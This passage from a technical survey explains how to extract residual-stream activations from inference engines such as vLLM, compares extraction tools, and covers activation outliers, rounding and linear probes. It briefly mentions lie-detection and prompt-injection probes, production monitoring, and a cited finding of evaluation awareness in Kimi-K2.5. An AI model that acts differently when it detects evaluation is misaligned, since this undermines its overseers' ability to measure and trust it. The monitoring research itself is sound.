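In vLLM's code for Llama, the residual stream is still available, but it is split across two tensors. One fused step adds a block's output to the stream and normalises the result for the next block, so each layer returns before its MLP's output has been added to the stream. The layer returns that output as `hidden_states` and the stream between the attention and MLP blocks as `residual`. The stream after the layer is their sum.

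In the width-4 example, layer 1 would return (0, 0, −1, 3) and (1, 1, 2, 0), which add up to (1, 1, 1, 3). The GPT-2 hook takes the first element of any tuple, so it would store (0, 0, −1, 3) without raising an error. SGLang returns the same pair as vLLM, and *ProbeX* found that in both, the sum had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the matching entry in Hugging Face's `hidden_states`. The small difference is consistent with rounding.

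#### Flattened batches

At every step, the engine can add new requests and remove finished ones. It puts the tokens from all active requests into one array of shape [tokens, width], with no batch dimension, so `stream[0, 2]` returns a single number, the third coordinate of the first token's vector.

Suppose a step includes a six-token prompt, one new token of a reply in progress, and a four-token prompt. The array has 11 rows, and the requests start at rows 0, 6 and 7, so the third token of the last prompt is row 9. The row assignments will be different at the next step. vLLM records these boundaries and which request each group of rows belongs to, and extraction code has to read both.

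The engine may also split a long prompt across several steps, pad the array to a size it has recorded, and compute a few tokens beyond the end of a reply. The extraction code then has to join the pieces and remove the padding and extra tokens.

#### Prompt tokens that the engine skips

When an engine reuses the KV cache of an earlier prompt with the same beginning, it doesn't run the model on the cached tokens again, so there are no residual stream vectors to copy for them. In an example from vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, cache blocks hold four tokens, and a 14-token prompt shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier prompt. vLLM reuses only full blocks, so it skips eight tokens and computes six. Code that assumes it has received all 14 vectors would assign the first new vector to position 0 instead of position 8.

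Prefix caching doesn't affect the last prompt token, because the engine must always compute its logits to start the reply. *ProbeX* found that probes on that token were unaffected, while monitors of earlier prompt tokens lost 94.4% of their coverage on requests with a shared beginning. Forcing the engine to recompute everything restored the coverage but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2. For a one-off dataset, turning prefix caching off is simpler, and it adds little computation if the texts have different beginnings.

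#### Models split across GPUs

Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each block among several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the block's output, and an operation called all-reduce adds the parts and gives every GPU the total. Each GPU then holds an identical, complete copy of the residual stream, so *vLLM-Lens* copies it from only one of them. Desai and colleagues' description of hidden states as "sharded across devices" in this setting normally applies only to activations inside the blocks, such as queries and MLP neuron values. Between blocks, some configurations also divide the stream among the GPUs by token to save memory.

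Before the all-reduce, each GPU has only its own part of the block's output. Suppose two GPUs compute (0, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 0, −3, 2) as their parts of layer 1's MLP output. A hook on the first GPU that adds its part to `residual` gets (1, 1, 4, 1) instead of (1, 1, 1, 3). This can happen in vLLM because a fused operation performs the all-reduce, addition and normalisation together after the block has returned its partial output. On some hardware, this operation also writes the new stream over the partial output's memory, so a reference stored without `.clone()` would change afterwards.

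Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to different GPUs, often in different machines. Each layer's activation vectors then exist only on the GPU that runs that layer, so a study of layers 10 and 70 may have to collect data from two machines.

### Extraction tools for inference engines

Several tools now extract activations inside vLLM. They differ mainly in whether they keep the recorded graphs and in how much data they move off the GPU.

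#### vLLM's own extraction

vLLM's built-in feature reuses code for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in parallel. Some draft models take residual stream vectors from the large model as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass these vectors on. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains the design. A dummy draft model receives the vectors and writes them into a KV cache of its own without drafting anything. A connector, which vLLM otherwise uses to move KV caches elsewhere, then saves them to disk. vLLM manages the dummy cache in the same way as the ordinary one, so the feature works with prefix caching.

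The vectors stay in GPU memory until the connector saves them, so the GPU can handle fewer requests at once. In Qwen3-8B, the keys and values for one token take up 144 KiB. Vectors from four layers add 32 KiB, or 22%, and vectors from all 36 layers would add 288 KiB, twice the size of the keys and values. For an 8,000-token prompt, the vectors from four layers take up 268 MB, so the server returns a file path instead of the vectors.

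The first version saved activations only for prompt tokens and made the engine wait for each write. According to vLLM's documentation, the feature can now save them for generated tokens too, and it writes in the background. The operator chooses the layers when starting the engine and has to stop it from splitting long prompts over several steps. Schmitt-Ulms gives no timings.

#### vLLM-Lens

Alan Cooney developed *vLLM-lens*, which is available from a UK government code repository. It adds PyTorch hooks to vLLM, uses the engine's list of boundaries to find each request's rows, and losslessly compresses the copied vectors in CPU memory. It supports models split across multiple GPUs and machines.

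In a test on one GPU, OPT-30B completed 1,000 prompts while the plugin copied one layer's activations at every token. The run was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, but 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's library and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was also 10.6 times as fast as the NNsight version for vLLM at the time, though a newer version of NNsight matched the plugin's speed on one GPU.

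The 20% overhead seems inconsistent with *ProbeX*, which reports that the plugin's hooks force vLLM into eager mode, adding 194% overhead. The difference in load probably explains much of the gap. *ProbeX* measured the overhead with one request at a time, when kernel launches take up a large share of each step, whereas a job with 1,000 prompts keeps the GPU busy. The plugin is therefore better suited to building datasets than to monitoring a single conversation.

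*vLLM-Lens* also gives timings for much larger models. Each run tested three lie-detection probes on 371 samples, using H100 GPUs:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Minutes:seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 (8-bit) | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 |

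These times show that a probe study on a trillion-parameter model can take minutes with 16 such GPUs. There were no matching runs without extraction, so we can't tell how much time it added. Some questions can only be studied in models of this size. For example, *vLLM-Lens* cites work by Read and colleagues (2026) that found awareness of being evaluated in Kimi-K2.5 but not in smaller models.

#### IBM's vLLM Hook

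The first version of vLLM Hook, IBM's plugin, also used PyTorch hooks, and measurements of how much it slows inference vary widely. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, timed a detector for prompt injection (commands hidden in a model's input). The detector reads attention from selected heads and raised the running time from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds, about 1%. Yu and colleagues instead had the plugin copy the vectors from every layer. With one request arriving per second, the median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 for plain vLLM.

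Part of the gap must come from how much data the plugin copied. IBM's *vLLM.hook* reports that when the plugin keeps only the last token, its latency doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 redesign of the plugin. By default, the plugin now reserves a fixed buffer for each layer and builds the copying into the recorded graphs. It uses PyTorch hooks only in eager mode. The slow timings from Yu and colleagues therefore don't apply to the redesigned plugin. The paper describes the overhead as small but gives no measurements.

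#### DMI

Yu and colleagues' DMI system also copies activations inside the recorded graph. A custom GPU operation writes each one into a ring buffer, a fixed area of GPU memory that is filled, emptied and reused. A separate CPU thread moves the contents off the GPU while the model continues running. The engine determines in advance which requests and tokens each step contains, so DMI can prepare the labels on the CPU and match them with the data later. When a model is split across GPUs, each GPU runs its own copy of DMI and labels its records with its place in the split.

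DMI slowed generation by 0.4% to 6.8% with seven capture points per layer in Hugging Face's library, compared with 34.0% to 59.8% for PyTorch hooks and 54.1% to 71.2% for NNsight. In vLLM under moderate load, DMI added about 6% overhead on average.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues helps explain why ordinary hooks are so slow. Replacing the GPU-side copying with Python callbacks raised the overhead of a generation step from 5.05% to 63.67%, and almost 95% of that overhead came from slower computation, not from moving data. *ProbeX* supports this finding with a simpler custom operation that copies one layer inside the graph and adds roughly 0% overhead in both vLLM and SGLang.

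The connection between GPU and CPU still limits how much DMI can export. When Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 capture points in a model, including full attention patterns, the overhead during prompt processing rose to between 575% and 726%. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. DMI can skip recording some requests, which reduced the overhead from 692% to 56% in one test. One of its strategies skips the newest requests first, so a dataset collected under heavy load would no longer be a random sample of the traffic.

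DMI's developers also compared it with vLLM's own extraction on Qwen3-4B. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, vLLM saved 37 hidden-state tensors per request, while DMI captured about 438 activations per forward pass, including queries, keys and MLP values. *DMI* reports that DMI had 15 to 17 times less overhead in this comparison, despite capturing 13 times as much data per token. The software is a research preview and supports only Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and models similar to GPT-2.

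#### OrigaMI

OrigaMI, the system Blum and colleagues describe, keeps the vectors on the GPU. A developer specifies what to compute, such as a probe score, and at which layers. OrigaMI compiles it into vLLM's recorded graph, and only the result leaves the GPU, typically a few bytes per request. An operator can switch a probe on or off in microseconds, whereas restarting the server takes 28 to 60 seconds.

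Throughput fell by an average of 1.84% across nine applications and four models of up to 123 billion parameters. Adding a steering vector at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B increased the time per token by 1.2%, compared with 154% for NNsight and 443% for TransformerLens.

These figures apply to small computations. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector into thousands of features, reduced throughput by up to 29.9% when run at five layers. OrigaMI also includes a modified FlashAttention that outputs the attention weights above a chosen threshold. This increased the time per token by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the weights.

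#### Comparing the costs

| Tool | How it gets the vectors | What it copied or computed in the test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's own extraction | KV cache of a dummy draft model | | No timings from its developer |
| vLLM-Lens | PyTorch hooks | One layer, all tokens | About 20% slower |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Buffers inside recorded graphs | | No timings |
| DMI | Ring buffer inside recorded graphs | All layers, all tokens | About 6% more latency |
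| OrigaMI | Computation inside recorded graphs | Probes and steering, results only | 1.84% lower throughput |

The percentages come from the tools' own developers, who used different models, GPUs and loads, so they can't be used to rank the tools. OrigaMI's low figure doesn't include exporting whole vectors, which a researcher needs to train a new probe. The experiments are more consistent in showing that copying inside the recorded graph adds far less overhead than turning the graph off, at least until the volume of data exceeds what the connection to the CPU can carry.

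### Who can extract activations

All these methods require control over the software that runs the model, or permission from whoever has that control. Anyone can download an open-weight model and extract its activations, but doing this for the largest models takes several machines with expensive GPUs. Researchers without that hardware can use shared services such as NDIF to study the models those services host.

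Commercial services for closed models normally return text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not residual stream vectors. The laboratories that own the models can extract these vectors, and they use them outside research too. Blum and colleagues cite Google's use of probes to detect misuse in its public Gemini service, as well as Anthropic's tests of probes on production traffic and its audits of model internals before release. Outside researchers can try the same methods on open models, but they can't repeat the measurements on Gemini or Claude unless Google or Anthropic gives them access.

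A provider could offer this access through an ordinary interface. vLLM's server already lets a client specify in each request whether to save the vectors of generated tokens as well as those of the prompt. Operators can also let clients choose where to save the file, but the documentation advises allowing this only for trusted clients, because the path can point anywhere on the server.

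## Size, outliers and rounding error in extracted vectors

An extracted vector usually contains thousands of small numbers and a few huge ones. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found a value of 17,664 in a Qwen3-8B vector whose median absolute value was 3.14. Such values can dominate comparisons between raw vectors, whatever the source texts are about. Rounding and software settings also change the numbers, though usually by much less.

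### Vectors get longer with depth

A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. In GPT2-XL, the length of residual stream vectors grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total, according to the 2023 forum post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. The forum post also reports that length decreased in some EleutherAI models.

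The post's favoured explanation is that normalisation makes old content hard to cancel, because a block reads only the rescaled vector, which lacks the original size needed to work out how much to subtract. Writing new content slightly larger than the old is easier. In support of this, the attention weights in GPT2-XL grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. This shows that the growth comes from the weights, but the reason for it is still a guess.

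Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, instead see the growth as a sign that the model encodes depth. In 16 models, they found that the learned multipliers in the normalisation steps grow and change direction from layer to layer. They then trained models with an explicit version of this pattern, which made the stream even larger. These models reached the loss of an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model with an estimated 3.4 times less compute. Growth is therefore not necessarily a defect, although the results don't establish that blocks use a vector's length as a signal of depth.

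The distance between residual stream vectors from layers 5 and 40 largely reflects their lengths. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the same update turns a long vector much less than a short one, so the size of an update is also hard to interpret alone.

### Massive activations

Researchers commonly call a coordinate a massive activation if its size is over 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size in the same vector. Chen and colleagues ran about 19.5 million tokens through each of 24 recent open models and found massive activations in 20 of them. The largest activation in each model ranged from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27b-it. Model size explains little of this range. Models that route tokens among several MLPs had largest activations 14 to 23 times smaller than those of ordinary models of similar size.

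Massive activations occur most often at the first token. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put each vocabulary item at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and over 98% of items produced massive activations in every model. The values appear suddenly, stay nearly constant through the middle layers, and disappear near the end. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 writes them and the MLP in layer 31 cancels them. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also traced them to a single early layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B.

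Causal masking helps explain the first token's massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. Sun and colleagues found that these maps push almost any first token towards one direction, which an early MLP greatly amplifies. The same can happen to full stops and line breaks, because some early heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also lists function words such as "the" and "of" among the tokens that attract a lot of attention, and such tokens often have massive activations too.

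Researchers still disagree about the details of the amplifier. Sun and colleagues' derivation assumes that the MLP's nonlinear function leaves its input nearly unchanged for these tokens. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that this approximately held in only one of six models. They traced the trigger to a single coordinate of the MLP's normalised input. In one Llama-3.2-1B example, coordinate 894 was 8.8 at the first token and no larger than about 1 at the other tokens. To test this, they fed the MLP random vectors and moved the largest value to different coordinates. The output had massive activations when that value was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in coordinate 0 or 1742.

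Some coordinates are also large at nearly every token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call these "residual sinks" in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinates 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000 at the first token, and coordinate 1423 remains large at most other tokens. Qwen3-Next has no massive activations (its maximum is 38.5), but coordinate 1572 is still unusually large throughout the text.

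#### Whether models need them

Qiu and colleagues argue that the outliers are useful for rescaling the other coordinates, since a larger outlier makes normalisation shrink all of them. The outlier itself adds little to the block's input, because its learned multiplier can be as small as 0.006, compared with an average of about 1. A 2-billion-parameter model failed to train when they capped the stream's values at 100, and a cap of 1,000 slightly raised its final loss.

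The evidence on removing outliers by redesigning the model is mixed. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to between 92 and 520, and perplexity was no worse. One of their replacements for normalisation squashes each coordinate separately. Qiu and colleagues tried the same kind of replacement and found much worse loss, even after tuning the learning rate. The two groups used different model sizes and training recipes, so it's hard to tell which result is more typical. But it seems clear that at least some models can do without massive activations if their design provides another way to do the same job.

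The groups measuring outliers don't always agree. Qiu and colleagues report that massive activations disappear in GPT-OSS, whereas Chen and colleagues measured a value of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b. A researcher is better off checking the specific model than relying on a description of its family.

### How one coordinate can hide the others

Cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores length, can be close to 1 even if two vectors share only a single large coordinate. Take these two:

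$$a = (100, 1, 2, -1), \qquad b = (100, -2, 1, 0)$$

Their last three coordinates are unrelated, with a dot product of −2 + 2 + 0 = 0. But the first coordinate adds 10,000 to the dot product, and each vector has a length of about 100.03, so

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{10{,}000}{\sqrt{10{,}006 \times 10{,}005}} \approx 0.9995.$$

Rotating both vectors would spread the large value over all four coordinates, so neither would have an obvious outlier, but their cosine similarity would still be 0.9995.

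Dropping the first token from the dataset removes the most extreme vectors. It doesn't help with $a$ and $b$ if they come from later tokens, where a residual sink can cause the same problem. Dropping the first token loses little information, because its vector can't depend on any other token. Shi and colleagues found that after the layer where massive activations appear, this vector has nearly the same direction for every input. But their evidence includes cosine similarity, which the largest coordinates dominate, so the smaller coordinates may still identify the token. This matters only when the text starts with an ordinary word rather than a special marker, because dropping the position then loses that word's vector.

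Subtracting the mean works better here. The researcher averages many vectors from the same layer, coordinate by coordinate, and subtracts the result from each one. If the mean is (100, 0, 0, 0), then $a$ and $b$ become (0, 1, 2, −1) and (0, −2, 1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0. Subtracting the mean also removes whatever the sampled texts have in common. If they are all in English, for example, it removes much of what marks them as English. The result also depends on the sample, which should exclude first tokens. In texts of 100 tokens, a value of 10,000 at the first token alone raises that coordinate's mean by 100.

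Mean subtraction can fail if the outlier varies. If the first coordinates of $a$ and $b$ are 100 and 110, and the mean is 105, subtracting it leaves −5 and 5. The cosine similarity becomes −0.82, so two unrelated vectors look nearly opposite. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation across the sample reduces this effect, but it also discards real differences in how much the coordinates vary.

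Scaling to unit length divides each vector by its norm. This makes vectors from different layers easier to compare, but it leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, including the 0.9995. Scaling also discards the vector's length, which determines how far a later write can turn it, and makes the small coordinates depend on the outlier. If $a$'s first coordinate were 50 instead of 100, its other three coordinates would be about twice as large after scaling, even though their original values were the same. The model's own normalisation has a similar effect, so scaled vectors may be closer to what the next block reads.

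A reasonable default for comparing texts at one layer is to drop the first token, subtract the mean, and then scale the vectors to the same length if their length doesn't matter. Mean subtraction is less necessary for a linear probe, because the probe's constant term can account for a fixed offset.

### The 2023 privileged-basis experiments

These outliers seemed to conflict with the rotation argument, which gives no reason for single coordinates of the stream to be special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. They counted a value as an outlier if its size exceeded 6. Across 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 at least once, with more in later layers.

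They also wanted a test that didn't depend on a threshold, so they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one vector of width $d$, with coordinates $x_j$ and coordinate mean $\bar{x}$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2\right)^2}.$$

If features point in random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If one coordinate held the whole vector, kurtosis would be close to 1,280. The kurtosis of the model's vectors averaged far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A value well above 3 suggests that the coordinates aren't arbitrary, though a value of 3 doesn't prove that they are.

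LayerNorm was one suspected cause of the heavy tails because it treats coordinates separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has one learned multiplier for the whole vector and doesn't subtract the mean. The new model performed just as well, and its activations had tails at least as heavy.

The other possible cause was limited numerical precision, which might make it useful to keep large and small values in different coordinates. Rotating the trained model's residual stream and adjusting its matrices to match raised the average loss slightly, by less than the variation between random seeds.

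Next they trained two models with fixed rotations between the stream and the blocks. In the first, every block used the same rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks used. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation, and only small tails remained. The outliers therefore seemed to come from many blocks learning in the same coordinates. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, so the outliers didn't have to line up with those coordinates for the model to perform as well.

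The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser used to train the model. Adam sets the size of each parameter's update using running averages of that parameter's gradient and squared gradient, so its updates depend on which coordinates the parameters are written in. Elhage and colleagues tentatively concluded that Adam was the cause, because they had ruled out other explanations but hadn't tried a different optimiser.

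### What later work found about Adam

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared optimizers on versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. Average kurtosis was 140 with Adam and about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't adjust the step size for each parameter. With the plain method, the model predicted text much worse even after training for eight times as long. Adding momentum fixed the predictions and gave a kurtosis of 5.

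They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing Adam's averages and then rotates the update back. It reduced kurtosis to 3.0 with about the same perplexity as Adam, but only when combined with two other changes. The first was a softmax that lets attention heads attend to nothing; without it, kurtosis was 323. The second was normalisation with a single multiplier; with a separate multiplier for each coordinate, kurtosis was 381.

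In 2023, Elhage and colleagues concluded that normalisation wasn't the cause because outliers survived without its separate multipliers. Kaul and colleagues complicated this conclusion by finding that outliers also survive without Adam's usual coordinates if those multipliers remain. Adam is therefore an important cause, but changing it alone doesn't remove the outliers.

Training settings also affect outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that kurtosis grew less with a lower learning rate, or with an optimiser that doesn't treat each parameter separately. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), changing only the optimiser, to Muon, left outliers in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, while a full training recipe built around Muon removed them.

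McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that chance determines which coordinates become outliers. They compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and the top three outlier coordinates did not overlap between runs. In one run, the final top three were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. A list of outlier coordinates to ignore therefore can't be reused for a retrained model.

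*S2D* (2026) treats the extreme sizes as mainly a by-product of optimisation. This view is partly compatible with that of Qiu and colleagues, although the two seem to contradict each other. A model may benefit from one large, nearly constant direction, while the optimiser determines whether that direction lines up with a coordinate. The rotated models of 2023 fit this reading, but they don't test whether a model benefits from such a direction.

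### Rounding in bfloat16

Many large models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. The gaps between neighbouring values double at each power of two:

| Size of the value | Gap to the next value |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 4 |
| 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 4,096 |

In bfloat16, the representable values between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart. If an MLP adds 1 to a coordinate that holds 600, the result rounds back to 600, and subtracting the snapshot before the MLP from the one after gives 0 for that coordinate. At the peak value in Gemma-3-27b-it, 696,320, the spacing is 4,096, so the next representable value is 700,416.

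Each rounding changes a value by at most about 0.4%, so small coordinates have small errors. Converting the stored vector to 32 bits doesn't restore precision already lost to rounding, but it prevents further loss in later arithmetic. Converting it to float16, the other common 16-bit format, can be worse. Float16 has smaller gaps between representable values, but it can't represent anything above 65,504, so Gemma's largest values would become infinite.

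### Why two extractions can differ

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. In bfloat16, adding 1 to 600 four times, with rounding after each step, gives 600. Adding the four 1s together first gives 604. GPUs usually keep more digits while adding up a long sum, so actual differences tend to be smaller, but they arise in the same way.

Batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies varying batch size as the main reason model services give different outputs for the same input. A server groups requests differently depending on how busy it is, and its software may then split the same sum into different parts. The lab's alternative operations keep the order fixed, but according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), they make matrix multiplication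 about 20% slower and don't guarantee identical results on different types of GPU.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bfloat16, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, even though the model always picked its most probable token. These figures probably overstate the problem for extraction. During generation, a tiny difference can change one token, and every later vector then depends on a different text. Extracting from saved tokens prevents this because the text is fixed. The study didn't test probes, so it doesn't show how often a probe's classification would change, though scores close to the threshold are the most likely to flip.

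The cosine similarity of 0.9999 that *ProbeX* found between vectors from different engines is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because two vectors with unrelated contents scored 0.9995 in the example above. Comparing probe scores, or cosine similarities after subtracting the mean, is a stricter test.

#### Quantised weights

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, often four or eight, which changes the function the model computes. The effect on probes can be small. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) cites tests by Duan on 840 combinations that involved quantisation. The median change in AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was between −0.0021 and −0.0062. Fine-tuning did more harm. But the paper also cites work by Kadadekar in which four-bit quantisation reduced refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points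 while output quality held up. Probes were poor at detecting this damage, so a probe that still works is weak evidence that the model behaves as before.

Comparing directions before and after quantisation has a further difficulty. Researchers often estimate a direction by subtracting the average vector of one class of examples from that of another, and this estimate is noisy. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* shows that the noise depends on

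$$\kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the width and $\rho$ the separation between the classes relative to their spread. (This $\kappa$ is unrelated to kurtosis.) Suppose there are 100 examples per class, the width is 4,096 and $\rho$ is 4. Then $\kappa$ is about 0.39. If the noise is equal in all directions, two independent estimates from the same model would have an expected cosine similarity of about $\kappa/(\kappa+2)$, or only 0.16. With 10,000 examples per class it would be 0.95. A low similarity after quantisation may therefore mean only that there were too few examples. The paper recommends splitting the data in half within each quantised model to see how well the estimate agrees with itself.

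#### Weights that a library has rewritten

Some software deliberately changes the vectors. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024), for example, rotates the residual stream before quantising a model, which spreads out the outliers. The rotation alone doesn't change the model's output, but a probe trained on the original vectors won't work on the rotated ones unless it is rotated too.

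TransformerLens's older model class makes two smaller changes. It folds the normalisation multipliers into the next matrix, which changes the normalised copy that a block reads but not the stream. It also centres the stream by subtracting the coordinate mean from everything that blocks write, so the vector (1, 1, 1, 3), whose mean is 1.5, becomes (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5). LayerNorm would have subtracted that mean anyway, so later blocks read the same values and the logits don't meaningfully change. Centring isn't valid for models with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

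Centring lowers the score of a linear probe with direction $\theta$ by the coordinate mean times the sum of $\theta$'s coordinates. Suppose a four-coordinate vector has a mean of 1.5 and its first two coordinates are both 1. A probe that reads only the first coordinate would score 1 before centring and −0.5 after it, while a probe with direction (1, −1, 0, 0) would score 0 both times. Because the coordinate mean can differ from token to token, adjusting the probe's threshold doesn't always correct the error. It is safer to train and run a probe on vectors from the same software with the same weight settings.

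## What one vector reveals and what it leaves out

A snapshot records one position at one layer, and the model goes on to compute with many. Suppose a model has processed $T$ tokens. Each layer works only from the vectors that the layer before it produced, so the current output scores depend only on the fixed parameters and the $T$ vectors after layer $l$:

$$\text{logits} = G_l\big(x_1^l, x_2^l, \dots, x_T^l\big)$$

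$G_l$ stands for the remaining layers, the final normalisation and the unembedding. Anyone who has all $T$ vectors can finish the forward pass without knowing the text. (In a model with several streams, each $x$ has to be the whole state at its position.)

The vector at the last token does not determine the next-token scores alone until after the last attention block, which in GPT-2 is in the middle of layer 12. For example, after layer 6, the vector at the full stop in "The dog eats the apples." holds 768 of the 4,608 numbers in the vectors at all six tokens. The attention block in layer 7 also uses keys and values computed from the vectors at " dog" and " apples". Changing the vector at " dog" after layer 6 can therefore change the next-token scores, even if the vector at the full stop after layer 6 stays the same.

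Even the full set of vectors after layer 6 is only enough to compute the current scores. When the model adds a token, it processes that token from layer 1, using the keys and values of the earlier positions at layers 1 to 6. It computed those from vectors at lower layers, which the set doesn't include. For six tokens, these keys and values add 55,296 numbers. The six token IDs could replace them, because the model can recompute everything from the IDs. So a single vector could still be complete indirectly, if it identified the text.

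### Whether one vector identifies the text

In theory it does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely give different vectors. Write $r(s; \theta)$ for the final-layer vector at the last token of prompt $s$ in a model with parameters $\theta$. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, and components that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The initial parameters must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

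$$s \neq s' \implies r(s; \theta) \neq r(s'; \theta).$$

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the parameters. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, where a random draw has probability zero of landing. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters for which the distance is not zero. They then show that gradient descent can't move a region with positive volume into the zero-volume set, so the vectors still differ after training with probability one. Someone could still make them match on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

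The result depends on the inputs being token sequences. As *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out, the operations inside a transformer are many-to-one on arbitrary vectors. Normalisation, for example, gives the same result for (1, 1, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 2, 6). Real prompts almost never produce such coincidences.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. But the theorem guaranteeing distinct vectors assumes exact arithmetic, and models store numbers with limited precision. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, and it takes about 17 bits to specify one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible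 texts than possible vectors, so some texts must share a vector. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, so this limit matters more for the guarantee than in practice.

Proving that a vector identifies a text is also much easier than finding the text. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the vectors at every position of one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and repeats this for each later position. A six-token text in GPT-2 takes at most about 300,000 trials, and the algorithm uses gradients to try likely candidates early. In a test on GPT-2, it recovered every 20-token prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. With only the last vector, a brute-force search would have to cover about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ six-token texts, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. They conclude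 that a service that stores vectors for all positions is in effect storing its users' prompts and should protect them accordingly.

They also conclude that when a probe fails, the information was not missing. That's true, but it reveals little about the model, because if a vector identifies the prompt, it also determines every fact that could be computed from the prompt. One such fact is whether the prompt's number of letters is prime, which the model may never have computed. A difference of 0.001 between vectors can separate two prompts without noticeably changing what any later block does. It is more useful to ask which information the vector holds in a form that later layers could easily read, and the simplest such form is a direction.

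### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for one direction. For a yes-or-no property, it turns a vector $x$ into a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the direction $\theta$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities match the labels of a set of examples. A probe on vectors of width 4,096 can nearly always fit a thousand examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, because the vectors have more dimensions than there are examples. Only accuracy on held-out examples is therefore a useful measure of the probe.

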